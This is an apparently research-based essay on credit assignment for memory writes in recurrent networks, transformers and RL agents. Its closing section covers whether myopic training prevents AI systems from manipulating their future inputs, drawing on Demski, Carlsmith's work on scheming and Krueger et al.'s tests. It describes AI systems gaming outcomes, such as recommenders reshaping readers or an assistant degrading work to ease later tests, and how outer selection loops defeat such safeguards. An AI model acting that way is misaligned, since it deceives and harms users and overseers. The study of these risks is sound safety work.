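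Truncation loses little of the gradient when gradients shrink quickly with delay. If the contributions from all delays point in the same direction and each is 0.9 times the one before, dropping delays above 50 steps loses about 0.5% of the total, while dropping those above 10 loses 31%. Aicher and colleagues prove a similar result for gradients that shrink on average beyond some delay, even if individual ones don't. They use this result to choose the truncation length during training, by measuring how fast the gradients shrink and estimating the bias from truncation.

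One test of adaptive truncation was copying ten symbols, which requires the network to remember each one for ten steps. With a fixed truncation of 5 steps the network failed to learn the task, and with 30 it learned much more slowly than with the better settings. The adaptive method used short truncations at first and lengthened them as the network learned. Early in training, gradients vanished quickly because the network hadn't yet learned to retain anything. A fast-shrinking gradient may therefore show only that the network currently forgets quickly, so it is poor evidence that the task wouldn't benefit from a longer memory.

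### Transformer-XL's cache

*Transformer-XL* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2019) applied this kind of cut to a language model that reads text in segments. At each layer, the model computes a vector called a hidden state for every token. It caches the hidden states of the previous segment, and tokens in the new segment can attend to them as well as to each other. A stop-gradient on the cached states keeps the backward pass inside the new segment.

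The model applies its current weights to the cached states to get the keys and values it attends to. A later loss can therefore train these weights to make better use of an old state, but it can't train the parameters that produced the state to make it more useful to the next segment. Those parameters still learn from how useful their states are within their own segment, as in Memorizing Transformers.

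Information can travel further than one segment because the cached states contain information from the segment before. The maximum reach grows with the number of layers times the segment length. With three layers and segments of four tokens, it is roughly twelve tokens, while gradients still cover at most four. On WikiText-103, Dai and colleagues trained with an attention length of 384 tokens and tested with 1,600, reaching a perplexity of 18.3, compared with 20.5 for the best earlier model. Hidden states trained for use at close range evidently remained useful further away, although comparing whole models doesn't isolate the cache's contribution.

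The *Recurrent Memory Transformer* (2022) passes a small group of memory vectors from one segment to the next and lets gradients flow back through them, so a loss in a later segment can train what the model stored in an earlier one.

### Predicting the missing gradient

Truncation treats the derivative from beyond the window as zero. Jaderberg and colleagues replace the zero with a learned prediction called a synthetic gradient. An added part of the network takes the state at the end of the window and predicts how future losses will change with it. In the four-step example, the write at step 3 should receive −0.5 from the question at step 6. If the prediction at the end of step 4 is −0.4, the write receives −0.4 before the question arrives.

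To train the predictor, the program runs the next window and compares the prediction with the gradient that comes back to the boundary. That gradient includes another prediction, made at the end of the next window. When a write is used two windows ahead, training therefore improves the later prediction first, which then improves the earlier one. Over many examples, credit can move back across any number of windows.

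Reinforcement learning uses value estimates in the same way. A value estimate predicts future reward from the current state, so training can use it in place of rewards that haven't arrived yet. If a network predicts future loss from its memory state, the derivative of that prediction can serve as a synthetic gradient.

With backpropagation over three steps, synthetic gradients increased the longest repeat-copy episode the network could solve from 5 steps to 33. Training the network to predict its later synthetic gradients as well increased the limit to 59. On Penn Treebank, a collection of English text, a network trained this way over five steps matched an ordinary network trained over 20 steps, with an error of 1.35 bits per character.

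The accuracy of the credit a write receives depends on the predictor. The state at the end of the window may not show whether anyone will ask about a fact. The best prediction is then an average over the possible outcomes, which still trains the write correctly on average. But a poor predictor can give a write too much credit, or credit in the wrong direction, and these errors can spread because each prediction helps to train the one before it.

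### Cutting at random

Tallec and Ollivier remove the bias without predicting anything. They choose at random whether to cut the gradient between each step and the next, and when they don't cut it, they multiply it by the inverse of the probability of not cutting.

Suppose the chance of a cut at each step is 0.25, which makes the average window four steps long. A gradient gets across three steps with probability 0.75³, or about 42%, and the program multiplies it by about 2.4 when it does, so the write receives the correct gradient on average. The estimate stays unbiased over longer delays but becomes very noisy, because a gradient gets across 20 steps only 0.3% of the time and the program then multiplies it by about 315.

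To limit the noise, Tallec and Ollivier make a cut less likely the longer the current window has lasted. In the row of 23 units, their method converged on all five runs with an average window of 16 steps. On Penn Treebank it reached 1.40 bits per character, compared with 1.43 for ordinary truncation. Both scores were worse than published ones for similar networks, so the improvement is at best modest evidence that the method helps on real text.

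### Carrying derivatives forward

Real-time recurrent learning doesn't need a backward pass through time. Alongside its state, the program keeps a table of how much each part of the state would change if each parameter changed. It updates the table at every step:

$$S_t = J_t + B_t\,S_{t-1}.$$

$S_t$ is the table, $J_t$ is the direct effect of the parameters at this step, and $B_t$ is the effect of the previous state on the current one.

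In the four-step example, the agent writes *a* × 1 at step 3, so the derivative of the memory with respect to *a* is 1. It stays at 1 through steps 4 and 5 because nothing changes the memory. At step 6, the derivative of the loss with respect to the memory is −0.5, so the derivative of the loss with respect to *a* is −0.5 × 1 = −0.5. The program never has to go back to step 3, so no truncation window limits the delay. The gradient can still vanish, because the table is also multiplied by $B_t$ at every step.

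*Massive Redundancy in Gradient Transport Enables Sparse Online Learning* (2026) reports that updating the table for a simple recurrent network with *n* units takes on the order of $n^4$ operations per step. With 1,000 units, the table holds about a billion derivatives, and each step takes about a trillion multiplications. Updating takes far less computation if each unit's next value depends only on its own previous value and the input. But Elsayed and colleagues note that this reduction holds only for a single recurrent layer, and that practical versions with several layers use an approximation. *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift* (2026) uses an approximation that needs less computation because it drops the non-local terms from the table, but this also removes some of the paths by which credit travels.

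The parameters usually change while the network runs, so older entries in the table no longer match them exactly. *Convergence Analysis of Real-time Recurrent Learning (RTRL)* (2025) studies this case for a class of recurrent networks and finds that the running estimate converges to the true gradient as the sequence goes on.

### Leaving the write untrained

Elsayed and colleagues truncate backpropagation to the current step in systems that learn from a stream of data and can't store any of it, so a loss has no gradient path to any earlier write. Their network therefore uses a fixed write rule and learns how to read. It stores each input together with the previous one, at an address computed from both inputs and a clock using random projections chosen before training. The network also learns how quickly stored material fades, but only from the effect on the current step.

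One study that used a fixed write rule tested whether training it would have helped by comparing the gradient from the latest step with the combined gradient from all earlier steps. The two gradients rarely conflicted for the parameters that control fading, but for the write parameters they were mostly unrelated and sometimes opposed. An update that ignored earlier steps could therefore make the writes worse. In a recall test with up to 512 different symbols, the network was more accurate with a fixed write rule than with a trainable one.

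Elsayed and colleagues also tested the network with delayed rewards. An agent saw several symbols, each paired with "left" or "right". After a delay it saw one of the symbols again and had to turn in the direction paired with it. With two, four or eight pairs, it succeeded more than 99% of the time by the end of training, compared with 84%, 67% and 63% for a recurrent network without such a memory. They credit the fixed write, which already stores each direction with its symbol, so the network only has to learn to read it. All of these tests were small. Because the write is fixed, the network also can't learn what to erase, and stored items interfere more as their number grows.

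### Discounted rewards and shared returns

Agents trained by reward have a credit horizon even when no gradient passes through their memory. When crediting an action, many methods multiply a reward that arrives *d* steps later by $\gamma^d$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of its value. Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues explain in *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value* (2018) that discounting reduces noise but limits learning to delays of roughly a few times $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. Like a vanishing gradient, discounting makes distant credit very small but not zero.

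In one task, an agent saw a coloured square, collected apples for 30 seconds, and then had to pick the matching square from four. The discount factor was 0.96, which reduces a reward to about a third after 25 steps, or less than two seconds. The delay was about 450 steps, so the first few moments received almost no credit for the final reward. The agent still solved the task because it stored every observation automatically, so training only had to improve what it did just before the reward.

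In a harder version, the agent had to find the square first, so an early action now needed credit from a late reward. Agents with discount factors close to 1 could learn this when the apples were worth nothing. Rewards for a varying number of apples added noise to the return for the search, which slowed or prevented learning. In the main version of the task, apple rewards had a standard deviation of about 25 points, while the correct match in the easier task had been worth 10.

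Hung and colleagues' Temporal Value Transport uses memory reads to decide where credit should go. When the agent reads strongly from an old memory, the program takes the reward the agent now expects and adds a share of it to the step that produced the memory. The search for the square gets credit directly, without the noise from the apples in between. They report that the method solves tasks intractable for existing algorithms, though they acknowledge that it relies partly on heuristics. The method gives no credit to a memory the agent never reads. It trains the action that brought the square into view, which changes what ends up in memory, but it doesn't train a decision about whether to store the square, because this agent stores everything.

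A return's boundary is a hard limit, like the end of a window. If the training program computes a separate return for the debugging assistant's Friday session, Monday's result adds nothing to the return for Friday's note, whatever the discount factor. If both sessions share a return and the successful build comes 200 steps after the note, the note is credited with 13% of the reward at a discount factor of 0.99 and all of it at 1. Hy-Memory's groups of five chunks work like separate windows.

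A value estimate at the end of Friday's session could give Friday's notes credit for Monday's results, but only if the estimator had been trained to link such notes to such results. Without that training, the assistant can still learn from notes that prove useful later the same day, and the habit may also help on Monday.

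## Experiments that block gradients into memory

To measure how much worse a system performs when later outcomes cannot train its memory writes, researchers can train it with and without a gradient path from later losses to its stored states, then compare the results.

### Hidden states as writes

In a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, each token of text occupies one position. Every layer computes a hidden state at each position, and the last layer's state is used to predict the next token. Later positions can also use these hidden states through attention, which compares a query with a key computed from each earlier state and averages the matching values. Computing a hidden state therefore acts as a write to memory, and attending to it later acts as a read. The write rule consists of the network's parameters, which are the same at every position.

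Training adds up the losses at all positions. If $\ell_j$ is the loss at position *j* and $\theta_i$ is the copy of the parameters used at position *i*, the full gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell = \sum_i \nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_i \;+\; \sum_i\sum_{j>i}\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j.$$

The first sum trains each position on its own prediction, and the double sum trains it on later predictions that use its states. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, removed the double sum and called the result myopic training. Whenever a position attends to an earlier hidden state, they apply a stop-gradient to that state. As with Transformer-XL's cache, the later loss can still train the query, key and value weights that read the state, but not the computation that produced it.

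Wu and colleagues wanted to know why hidden states help later predictions. Suppose a text mentions that Ann was born in 1990 and later gives her age in 2026. Working out "36" at the word "1990" does little to predict the next word but saves work later. They call this pre-caching. Recognising that Ann is a person, however, helps predict both the next verb and a pronoun several sentences later. They call such features breadcrumbs, because the model computes them for immediate use and later positions happen to benefit.

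A myopic model can leave breadcrumbs, but it has no incentive to pre-cache. Formally, its parameters $\tilde\theta$ satisfy

$$\tilde\theta \in \arg\min_{\theta}\sum_i \ell_i(\tilde\theta,\dots,\tilde\theta,\theta),$$

which means that no other parameters would improve the immediate predictions if the earlier states stayed as they are. The myopia gap is the best loss such a model can reach minus the best loss without the restriction. Wu and colleagues prove that myopic training finds a solution of this kind under conditions that include a convex loss. Neural networks don't meet those conditions, so the measured gaps are estimates.

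### Tasks that need early preparation

Wu and colleagues built a task that rewards pre-caching. At each position, the network sees a random number $x_n$ and a switch $z_n$, which is 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise. It must output

$$y_n = z_n\sum_{i=1}^{10}\sin(10\,x_{n-i}) + (1-z_n)\,x_n.$$

The sine of the current number never helps with the current answer, but it may be needed for the answer at any of the next ten positions. A two-layer network can compute one sine at each position in its first layer, then read and add up the earlier sines in its second. If it doesn't compute the sines in advance, it has to read ten raw numbers and compute all their sines in a single layer.

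The loss was between 0.003 and 0.096 with ordinary training, depending on *p*, and between 0.97 and 1.26 with myopic training. Always answering zero would have given a loss of 1.26. Linear probes, which are simple models fitted to the hidden states, could recover the current number's sine from the first layer of the ordinarily trained network. They could do so even at *p* = 0.01, so the network had learned to compute each sine in advance despite about a 90% chance that it would never be needed.

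The failure depends on how much computation can take place after the read, and the experiment doesn't rule out that a deeper network might compute the sines later. Wu and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on multiplication, a less artificial task, using networks with the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 design and numbers of up to eight digits. Both gave essentially perfect results when one number had at most three digits. When the networks multiplied a four-digit number by an eight-digit one, accuracy was 99% with ordinary training and 26% with myopic training.

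Wu and colleagues also padded numbers of up to five digits with zeros, which gave the network extra positions to work on the answer. Extra padding improved the ordinary network, which then multiplied two five-digit numbers with 99% accuracy, but it reduced the myopic network's accuracy from 39% to 5%. Myopic training doesn't reward useful work at a padding position, because the only thing to predict there is another zero. They add that longer inputs also make it harder for attention to find the relevant digits, which accounts for part of the drop.

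### Ordinary text

On text, the gap was much smaller. Wu and colleagues trained the same GPT-2 design from scratch on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens. The loss was 3.28 with ordinary training, 3.40 with myopic training, and 5.33 for a version that could not use earlier states. The myopic model did slightly better than the ordinary one near the start of a passage, where there was little earlier text to use, and fell behind as the passage went on.

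One experiment tested whether the ordinary model predicted the next token less accurately because it was also preparing for later ones. The ordinary model was frozen, and a second model was trained to read its past states. The second model could concentrate on the next token because the frozen model had already done any preparation. Its loss was 3.26, only 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's, so preparing for later tokens did little to worsen GPT-2's next-token predictions. The experiment used passages of 64 tokens, so it can't show whether the same holds for information needed thousands of tokens later.

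Wu and colleagues tested Pythia, a family of language models, in sizes from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters and found that the gap grew steadily from the 70-million-parameter model upward. They concluded that pre-caching matters more in larger models.

That conclusion is plausible, but the training method makes the trend hard to interpret. The Pythia models started from ordinary pretrained checkpoints and then received about 640 million tokens of further training, either ordinary or myopic. The myopic models may have kept some of the preparation they learned during pretraining, which would make the gap too small. Models that relied on such preparation may also have had too little time to adapt to myopic training, which would make the gap too large. If larger models adapt more slowly, the gap could grow with size for that reason alone.

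### What later studies found

In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) repeated myopic training on simple children's stories, again in 64-token passages. Their tiny models had a loss of 3.29 with myopic training and 2.53 with ordinary training. This gap of 0.76 is over six times the gap for GPT-2, so model size can't be the only influence on the gap.

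Where each experiment blocks the gradient may explain part of the difference. Rofin and colleagues describe blocking it after the model has computed the keys and values, while Wu and colleagues block it before. If the gradient is blocked after, a loss can't train the key and value weights to make an earlier state easier to read. Some of the 0.76 may therefore arise because the model reads earlier states less well.

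Probes recovered grammatical features, such as whether a word is a noun, about equally well from ordinary models and from myopic ones, which are trained without gradients from later positions. Learning syntax evidently doesn't require those gradients, but one toy task did. The model saw a random sequence and had to find which token most often followed "A". One solution is to mark every position whose previous token is "A", then look up the marked positions. The mark doesn't help predict the next random token, and the myopic models never learned the task.

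Rofin and colleagues also identified a source of useful writes besides pre-caching and breadcrumbs, which they call circuit sharing. Every position uses the same parameters, so a feature that training develops at positions where it is immediately useful also appears at positions where it isn't. The same thing happened in the truncation example with a four-step window, where a write at step 5 trained the parameter that the agent also used at step 3.

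One experiment measured the effect of gradients from later positions in a small transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model keeps track of some squares even though they don't affect which moves are legal next. For those squares, the estimated contribution of the model's immediate predictions was indistinguishable from zero. Circuit sharing (95% interval 2.9 to 9.9) and gradients from later positions (0.6 to 3.1) both contributed, and sharing probably contributed more.

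An analysis of Gemma 2, a pretrained language model from Google, found that features that help predict tokens several places ahead tended to be those that mainly affect the immediate next token, which favours the breadcrumbs hypothesis. But the analysis used simple linear predictions of up to five tokens further ahead and found only a correlation in a finished model, so it can't show what training without later gradients would have produced.

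In *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) kept all the gradients but used separate positions for prediction and memory. Their model adds an extra position after every token and predicts from it. The states at the extra positions disappear after 64 tokens, while those at the original tokens remain available to later positions. Compared with a standard transformer, this lowered the loss from 3.107 to 3.065 at 53 million parameters and from 2.458 to 2.390 at 1.7 billion.

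A control model suggests that the advantage does not widen because of a growing conflict between present and future uses. The control had the same extra positions and used them both to predict and to store lasting states. Its losses were 3.086 and 2.410, so separating prediction from storage accounts for about 0.02 of the gain at either model size. The rest of the gain, including its growth with size, also appeared in the control.

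Monea and colleagues found that the separated model depended more on its old states than the control did. Limiting access to the 64 most recent states hurt the separated model 1.4 to 2.2 times as much. The experiments used one collection of text and mostly single training runs, although three repeated runs at one size confirmed the advantage. The consistent gain of 0.02 suggests that present and future uses compete, but only slightly.

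### Cutting between segments

The *Recurrent Memory Transformer* allows a finer-grained test because the number of earlier segments that gradients pass back through is a training setting. When this number is zero, the memory vectors still carry information forward, but a stop-gradient prevents gradients from reaching the previous segment. The table gives perplexity on WikiText-103 with 50-token segments. Without memory, perplexity was 39.05.

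| Memory vectors | No earlier segments | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.33 | 28.71 | 28.44 | 28.40 | – |
| 5 | 30.32 | 27.05 | 26.83 | 26.75 | 26.67 |
| 10 | 30.69 | 27.95 | 26.62 | 26.37 | 26.25 |

The memory helps even when no gradient passes between segments. Blocking the gradient here removes more of the training signal than in myopic GPT-2, where each hidden state is still trained on an immediate prediction. The memory vectors come at the end of a segment, and the text tokens before them can't attend to them, so the segment's own loss doesn't depend on their content. With the gradient blocked, any useful content has to come from parameters that the model learned while predicting text, which is a strong form of circuit sharing.

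With one or five memory vectors, letting gradients pass back through one earlier segment brings most of the remaining improvement. With ten vectors, the result varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 1.32. Backpropagating through more segments also requires more computation per training step, and training became unstable with larger memories.

In some configurations, models learned to write useful memories less reliably without gradients from later segments. With 150-token segments and 25 memory vectors, blocking gradients to earlier segments gave a perplexity of 29.73, almost the same as the 29.95 without any memory. Passing gradients through one earlier segment reduced it to 24.91. The 29.73 result has no reported measure of variation, so it may reflect one bad run. With ten vectors and the same segment length, the model with blocked gradients reached 26.85.

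A larger store can make up for the missing gradient. Transformer-XL, which never passes gradients into its cache, reached 26.54 when it cached the states of 50 tokens, or 800 vectors across 16 layers. The Recurrent Memory Transformer reached 26.67 with five vectors when gradients could train what it stored in them. Later gradients seem to matter most when the memory is too small to keep everything.

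The same network also copied and reversed sequences with no gradient passing between segments, and outperformed Transformer-XL as the number of segments grew. The sequences were only 24 symbols long and the network needed every symbol, so it had to learn how to store them in memory but not how to select which ones to keep.

### MERLIN and training by prediction

Wayne, Hung and colleagues blocked a different gradient in *Unsupervised Predictive Memory in a Goal-Directed Agent* (2018). Their agent, MERLIN, moves through simulated rooms and has to remember what it has seen. At every step, its memory-based predictor compresses its observations into a state variable $z_t$ and stores it in the next free row of memory. The policy, which chooses the actions, reads the state variable and the memory.

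A stop-gradient separates the policy from the state variable $z_t$. The reward gradient trains the policy's choices and its memory reads, but it can't change how the predictor compresses and stores observations. The predictor instead learns to predict the next state variable and to reconstruct the current observation, including the image, the agent's motion and any text instruction.

The predictor also learns to estimate the future reward, so the cut doesn't remove reward from its training. Its target for a step *t* in a training window that ends at step *k* is

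$$R_t = \sum_{i=t}^{k}\gamma^{\,i-t}\,r_i \;+\; \gamma^{\,k+1-t}\,V(z_{k+1}),$$

where *V* estimates the reward still to come after the window. A later outcome can therefore still train what MERLIN writes, even though the policy's gradient can't. This makes reward prediction a credit path.

Wayne and colleagues compared MERLIN with two agents trained end to end by reward. One had only an LSTM, and the other, RL-MEM, also had an external memory with a reading mechanism similar to MERLIN's. On a card-matching game with eight hidden pairs, MERLIN found an optimal strategy, while the other agents failed to learn the game. In 90-second trials in a large maze, MERLIN returned to a goal more than twice as often as the other agents.

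Another task tested whether the agent stored information before that information had any value. The agent collected apples in a maze with a different object in each of two side rooms, then did an unrelated task. Afterwards it saw one of the objects in a glass box and had one chance to choose the room where it had seen that object. MERLIN learned to choose correctly, while the end-to-end agents performed at chance. The delay was longer than the window over which gradients could travel.

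That window was only 1.3 seconds, although the longest task lasted six minutes. With a window ten times as long, RL-MEM improved on a few tasks, but it still did worse than MERLIN and needed much more training. The longer window didn't help in a task that required remembering hidden platforms in three mazes. In the card game, the original window already covered the whole episode, so the end-to-end agents had an unbroken gradient path, but they still failed. An unbroken path doesn't help much if the reward signal it carries is too noisy to teach the agent what to store.

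MERLIN differs from RL-MEM in several ways, so this comparison doesn't show that blocking a gradient improves memory. Wayne and colleagues say the block is "not necessary" and that they included it to show that the policy and predictor can learn independently. The prediction training mattered more. Removing either the sensory predictions or the reward prediction reduced performance or slowed learning. When reward prediction had very little weight, the stored states became insensitive to reward and performance fell sharply.

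MERLIN also adds a weighted sum of later state variables to each memory row. A row written near a landmark can therefore include information about a goal the agent reached afterwards. In a task where objects had hidden values, a classifier identified an object's value from this added part with 93% accuracy. The addition follows a fixed formula, so later events change the contents of an old entry without training the write rule. It also improved performance, so it is another possible explanation for MERLIN's lead over RL-MEM.

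### How much useful writing survives

The share of memory's benefit that remains after blocking gradients gives a rough comparison of the language results. In GPT-2, using earlier states lowered the loss by 2.05 with ordinary training and 1.93 with myopic training, so 94% of the benefit remained. For the Recurrent Memory Transformer with 50-token segments, converting perplexity to the same kind of loss gives 61% to 69%. The configuration with 150-token segments and 25 memory vectors kept only 4%. These models and baselines differ too much for the percentages to measure one common quantity, but the order makes sense because GPT-2's states kept their own prediction loss, while the memory vectors had to rely on shared parameters.

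The clearest failures came on tasks where the model had to compute an intermediate result before it was useful, such as the sines, the marks after "A" and the partial work of a long multiplication. An average loss on text can hide this weakness, because most tokens don't depend on such a result. The 6% of the benefit that GPT-2 lost could be spread over many predictions or concentrated in a few that depended on an earlier result.

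None of these gradient blocks removed all the training signal for memory writes. GPT-2 was still trained on its immediate losses, though not through the effect of its writes on future ones. MERLIN's writes received no gradient from the policy, but they were still trained through a prediction of future reward. The fixed write rule that Elsayed and colleagues tested is closer to having no training signal. It still supported good recall, but it could not learn to give some inputs more space than others, or to do a calculation early to save work later.

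## Whether blocking credit keeps a system from writing for its own future

Blocking credit usually makes a memory less useful, but some safety researchers want to do it on purpose. A system that can change its own future inputs may score better by making those inputs easier instead of doing its job better. For example, a news recommender could predict clicks more accurately by driving away the readers who are hardest to predict.

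Suppose the debugging assistant could do Friday's task slightly less well and leave the codebase in a state that makes Monday's tests easier to pass. If Monday's result never adjusts the rule behind Friday's choice, training uses only Friday's lower score and makes the choice less likely. Methods that pass rewards between sessions, such as Memory-R2, remove this protection. The argument also applies only to writes that lower the current session's score. Training does not discourage a write that leaves that score unchanged, whatever the write does later.

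### Why gradients may not favour manipulation

Demski (2019), in *Partial Agency*, makes the argument using the example of a network that learns to answer questions one at a time. A slightly worse answer to the first question might change the second question and make it much easier. The update after the first question would weaken whatever produced the worse answer. The update after the second would strengthen whatever answered that question, which need not be the part of the network that made it easier.

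Demski compares the parts that share the gain without taking the loss to parasites. If a part loses 0.1 on the first question through manipulation that gains 1 on the second, but twenty parts share the gain equally, it gets back only 0.05. Over time it falls behind parts that answer the first question well. Reinforcement learning that credits earlier actions with later rewards doesn't have this limitation.

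The same part of the network might do both jobs, in which case the manipulation would reinforce itself. Demski considers this possible but fragile. The circuit sharing that Rofin and colleagues measured suggests that such overlap isn't rare, although they did not study manipulation. Demski presents the argument as rough intuition and leaves open whether anyone can formalise it.

Demski also gives two caveats about inner optimisers, which are trained networks that search for ways to reach a goal. An inner optimiser could exploit its own preparations better than other parts of the network, so it would keep most of the gain. It could also give short-sighted answers on the training data while having longer-term aims.

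In the comments, Wei Dai raised a different problem. A system that cares only about the current question might still tamper with the recorded answer to that question. Demski agreed that short-sightedness alone does not rule this out.

### Where an episode ends

Developers often divide training into episodes, such as games of chess or conversations. *The Credit Assignment Problem* points out that this assumes the rewards in each episode depend only on the actions in that episode. The assumption fails if a notes file persists between episodes, because what the system writes in one episode can affect its rewards in a later one.

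Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, calls such a natural-seeming unit the intuitive episode and contrasts it with the incentivised episode, the period over which training directly pressures a model to care about results. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, no gradient can respond to events more than six months after an action, so the incentivised episode lasts at most six months and may be much shorter. The incentivised episode plays the same role for a model's actions in general as the credit horizon does for its memory writes.

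The two kinds of episode can differ without anyone noticing. The experiments on pre-caching showed that a language model does have an incentive to prepare for later tokens, but a developer who calls each next-token prediction an episode might conclude that it has none.

In a comment on Carlsmith's text, a reader objects that the concept of the incentivised episode is confused, because its definition fixes which period supplies the rewards but not which goals those rewards favour. For instance, a developer could reward a model during a ten-minute session for showing signs that it has goals for next year. This is a good reason not to treat the incentivised episode as a limit on the goals a model can develop. The narrower point still holds, because an update can't depend on an event that hasn't happened yet.

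### A test with a one-bit store

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether short-sighted training works as intended. They call an incentive for a behaviour present if the behaviour would improve performance, revealed if the learner would pick up the behaviour more often than chance given enough capacity and training, and pursued if the learner behaves that way. Blocking credit leaves the incentive present but is meant to keep it from being revealed to the learner.

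A learner may fail to pursue an incentive that its training reveals because of limited capacity, too little training, or bad luck. Krueger and colleagues therefore designed two "unit tests" simple enough that they could expect a learner to pursue any revealed incentive.

In the reinforcement learning test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action. The table gives its reward at each step.

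| Previous action | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step, while one that always defects earns −0.5. The agent receives no observations, so its previous action works as a one-bit store that it can write to but can't read. The stored bit affects only the next reward.

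The agent has one parameter, which sets its probability of defecting. The score-function estimator trains this parameter with a discount factor of 0, so each action gets credit only for its immediate reward. The agent passes the test if it learns to defect, because cooperating would mean it had learned to invest in its own future.

The other test uses supervised learning. The learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero, and its loss is the squared error. The best immediate prediction is zero for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected loss now, so doing this lowers the long-run loss if the first number's variance is greater than 0.25. The learner passes if it doesn't manipulate the first number this way.

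Ordinary short-sighted learners passed both tests almost every time. In the prisoner's dilemma, this follows from the score-function estimator. The agent's previous action has already determined whether the reward will include the extra 1, so that bonus is the same whichever action the agent now takes. It therefore acts as a baseline, and its expected contribution to the gradient is zero.

Carlsmith discusses a similar game and wonders whether an agent in a good episode might be reinforced for having got there. With this estimator, an unexpectedly high reward can strengthen cooperation in one run, but over many runs it strengthens defection just as much.

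### Selection by an outer loop

The result changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training. This method trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, including their parameters, and then randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. In both tests the inner training stayed short-sighted, but large populations often learned the behaviour that sacrificed present performance for later gains. This behaviour was more common with larger populations and shorter intervals between selections.

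One explanation is that selection responds to effects that the inner updates leave out. A learner that cooperated during the interval ends with higher rewards, so the outer loop copies its parameters. To test this, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer loop that used the score-function estimator to maximise the total reward over several steps. The agents again learned to cooperate, but only when the total covered more than one step.

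Population-based training also produced cooperation when it selected agents after every step. Suppose five agents are cooperating and each earns 0. If one switches to defecting, it earns 0.5, and the outer loop replaces another agent with a copy of the defector. At the next step, the copy earns 0.5 because the agent it replaced had cooperated, while the original earns −0.5 because it defected on the previous step. The outer loop then replaces the original with its copy, so defection doesn't spread to the three remaining cooperators at that step. Cooperation can therefore persist under selection on a single reward, because that reward also depends on the previous action.

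This is experimental evidence that an outer loop can get around blocked credit, though only in very small problems. Carlsmith gives the example of training 1,000 agents on 100 games of StarCraft each and keeping the one that does best in the last game. An agent that sacrificed earlier games to improve its final result would have an advantage. Researchers who try several training methods and keep the best one create a similar pressure, but Carlsmith expects it to be much weaker than the pressure from gradient descent.

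The same reasoning applies to a developer who tests several versions of the debugging assistant for a month and keeps the most successful. The choice depends partly on how well each version's notes helped in later sessions, even if training never passes credit back through the notes file. How strongly this selection would change the notes is an open question.

### Moving learners between environments

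Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, in which several learners rotate through copies of the environment. Each learner's action affects the next learner to use that copy, so if a learner cooperates, a competitor gets the extra reward. If there are more learners than steps between selections, no learner returns to a copy in time to benefit from its own earlier actions.

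Context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training in both tests, except in small populations with short intervals. With ten learners and selection after every step, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

The remedy failed in a more complicated simulation of a news recommender, with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Showing readers an article increased their interest in its topic, and readers who liked what they saw used the service more. The recommender learned to predict clicks, but its choices also changed who would be reading later and what they would want. The readership therefore stored the effects of earlier recommendations.

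With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner and changed its readership faster. Its faster learning explains only part of the faster change. When Krueger and colleagues compared recommenders at the same level of accuracy, those with population-based training had caused more change once accuracy exceeded 60%, though less below that level. The researchers built the changes in readership into the simulation, so it shows that an outer loop can amplify such changes, but not how large they would be on a real news site.

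Context swapping did not noticeably reduce the changes. It mainly slowed learning in the recommenders without population-based training. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the method doesn't suit this environment because the copies diverge, so a recommender that has learned to serve one readership then has to serve another with different interests.

### Correlation between present and past actions

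A short-sighted learner can also cooperate without an outer loop. Krueger and colleagues tested Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from the rewards that followed it. With a discount factor of 0, the estimate was the average immediate reward. The agent usually took the action with the higher average but chose at random 10% of the time. In three of the first five runs, it settled into cooperating about 80–90% of the time.

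The averages are misleading because they combine rewards from different periods. While the agent mostly cooperates, cooperating earns about −0.05 on average, and an occasional defection earns about 0.45. These defections gradually raise the average for defecting above the average for cooperating. The agent then switches to defecting and soon earns −0.5 at most steps, which lowers the average for defecting again. It returns to cooperating before it has learned that defecting always earns 0.5 more from the same starting point.

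Q-learning never credits an action with the next step's reward, but the agent tends to repeat its actions, so that reward often counts towards the same action anyway. Past cooperation therefore raises the estimated value of present cooperation. The score-function estimator avoids this error because it compares actions under the agent's current probabilities, and the previous action can't systematically bias the comparison towards either one.

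This evidence is weaker than the evidence for outer loops. The agent mostly cooperated in only 10 of 30 runs, even though the researchers gave it an invented memory of earning −0.5 by defecting and made it begin as if it had just cooperated. Without such a start, it always learned to defect. But once cooperation was established, it persisted in runs of 50,000 steps, and context swapping prevented it every time.

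A similar error could arise when developers pool data from several versions of an assistant, each with its own notes. Sessions that begin with good notes will tend to score well. Training on the best sessions would then favour the versions that wrote those notes, even if each session's score counted only towards that session. This is an argument by analogy that Krueger and colleagues did not test.

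### Habits learned over shorter delays

Training over short delays can also teach a system to write things that help after long delays, because the same parameters produce every write. The truncation experiments by Jaderberg and colleagues are good evidence that blocking credit beyond some point doesn't stop a system from writing things that are useful later.

A system can write useful notes even if its write rule receives no credit from them, as MemQ's frozen language model did. That model was writing for the future in the ordinary sense, but its designers had decided that it should.

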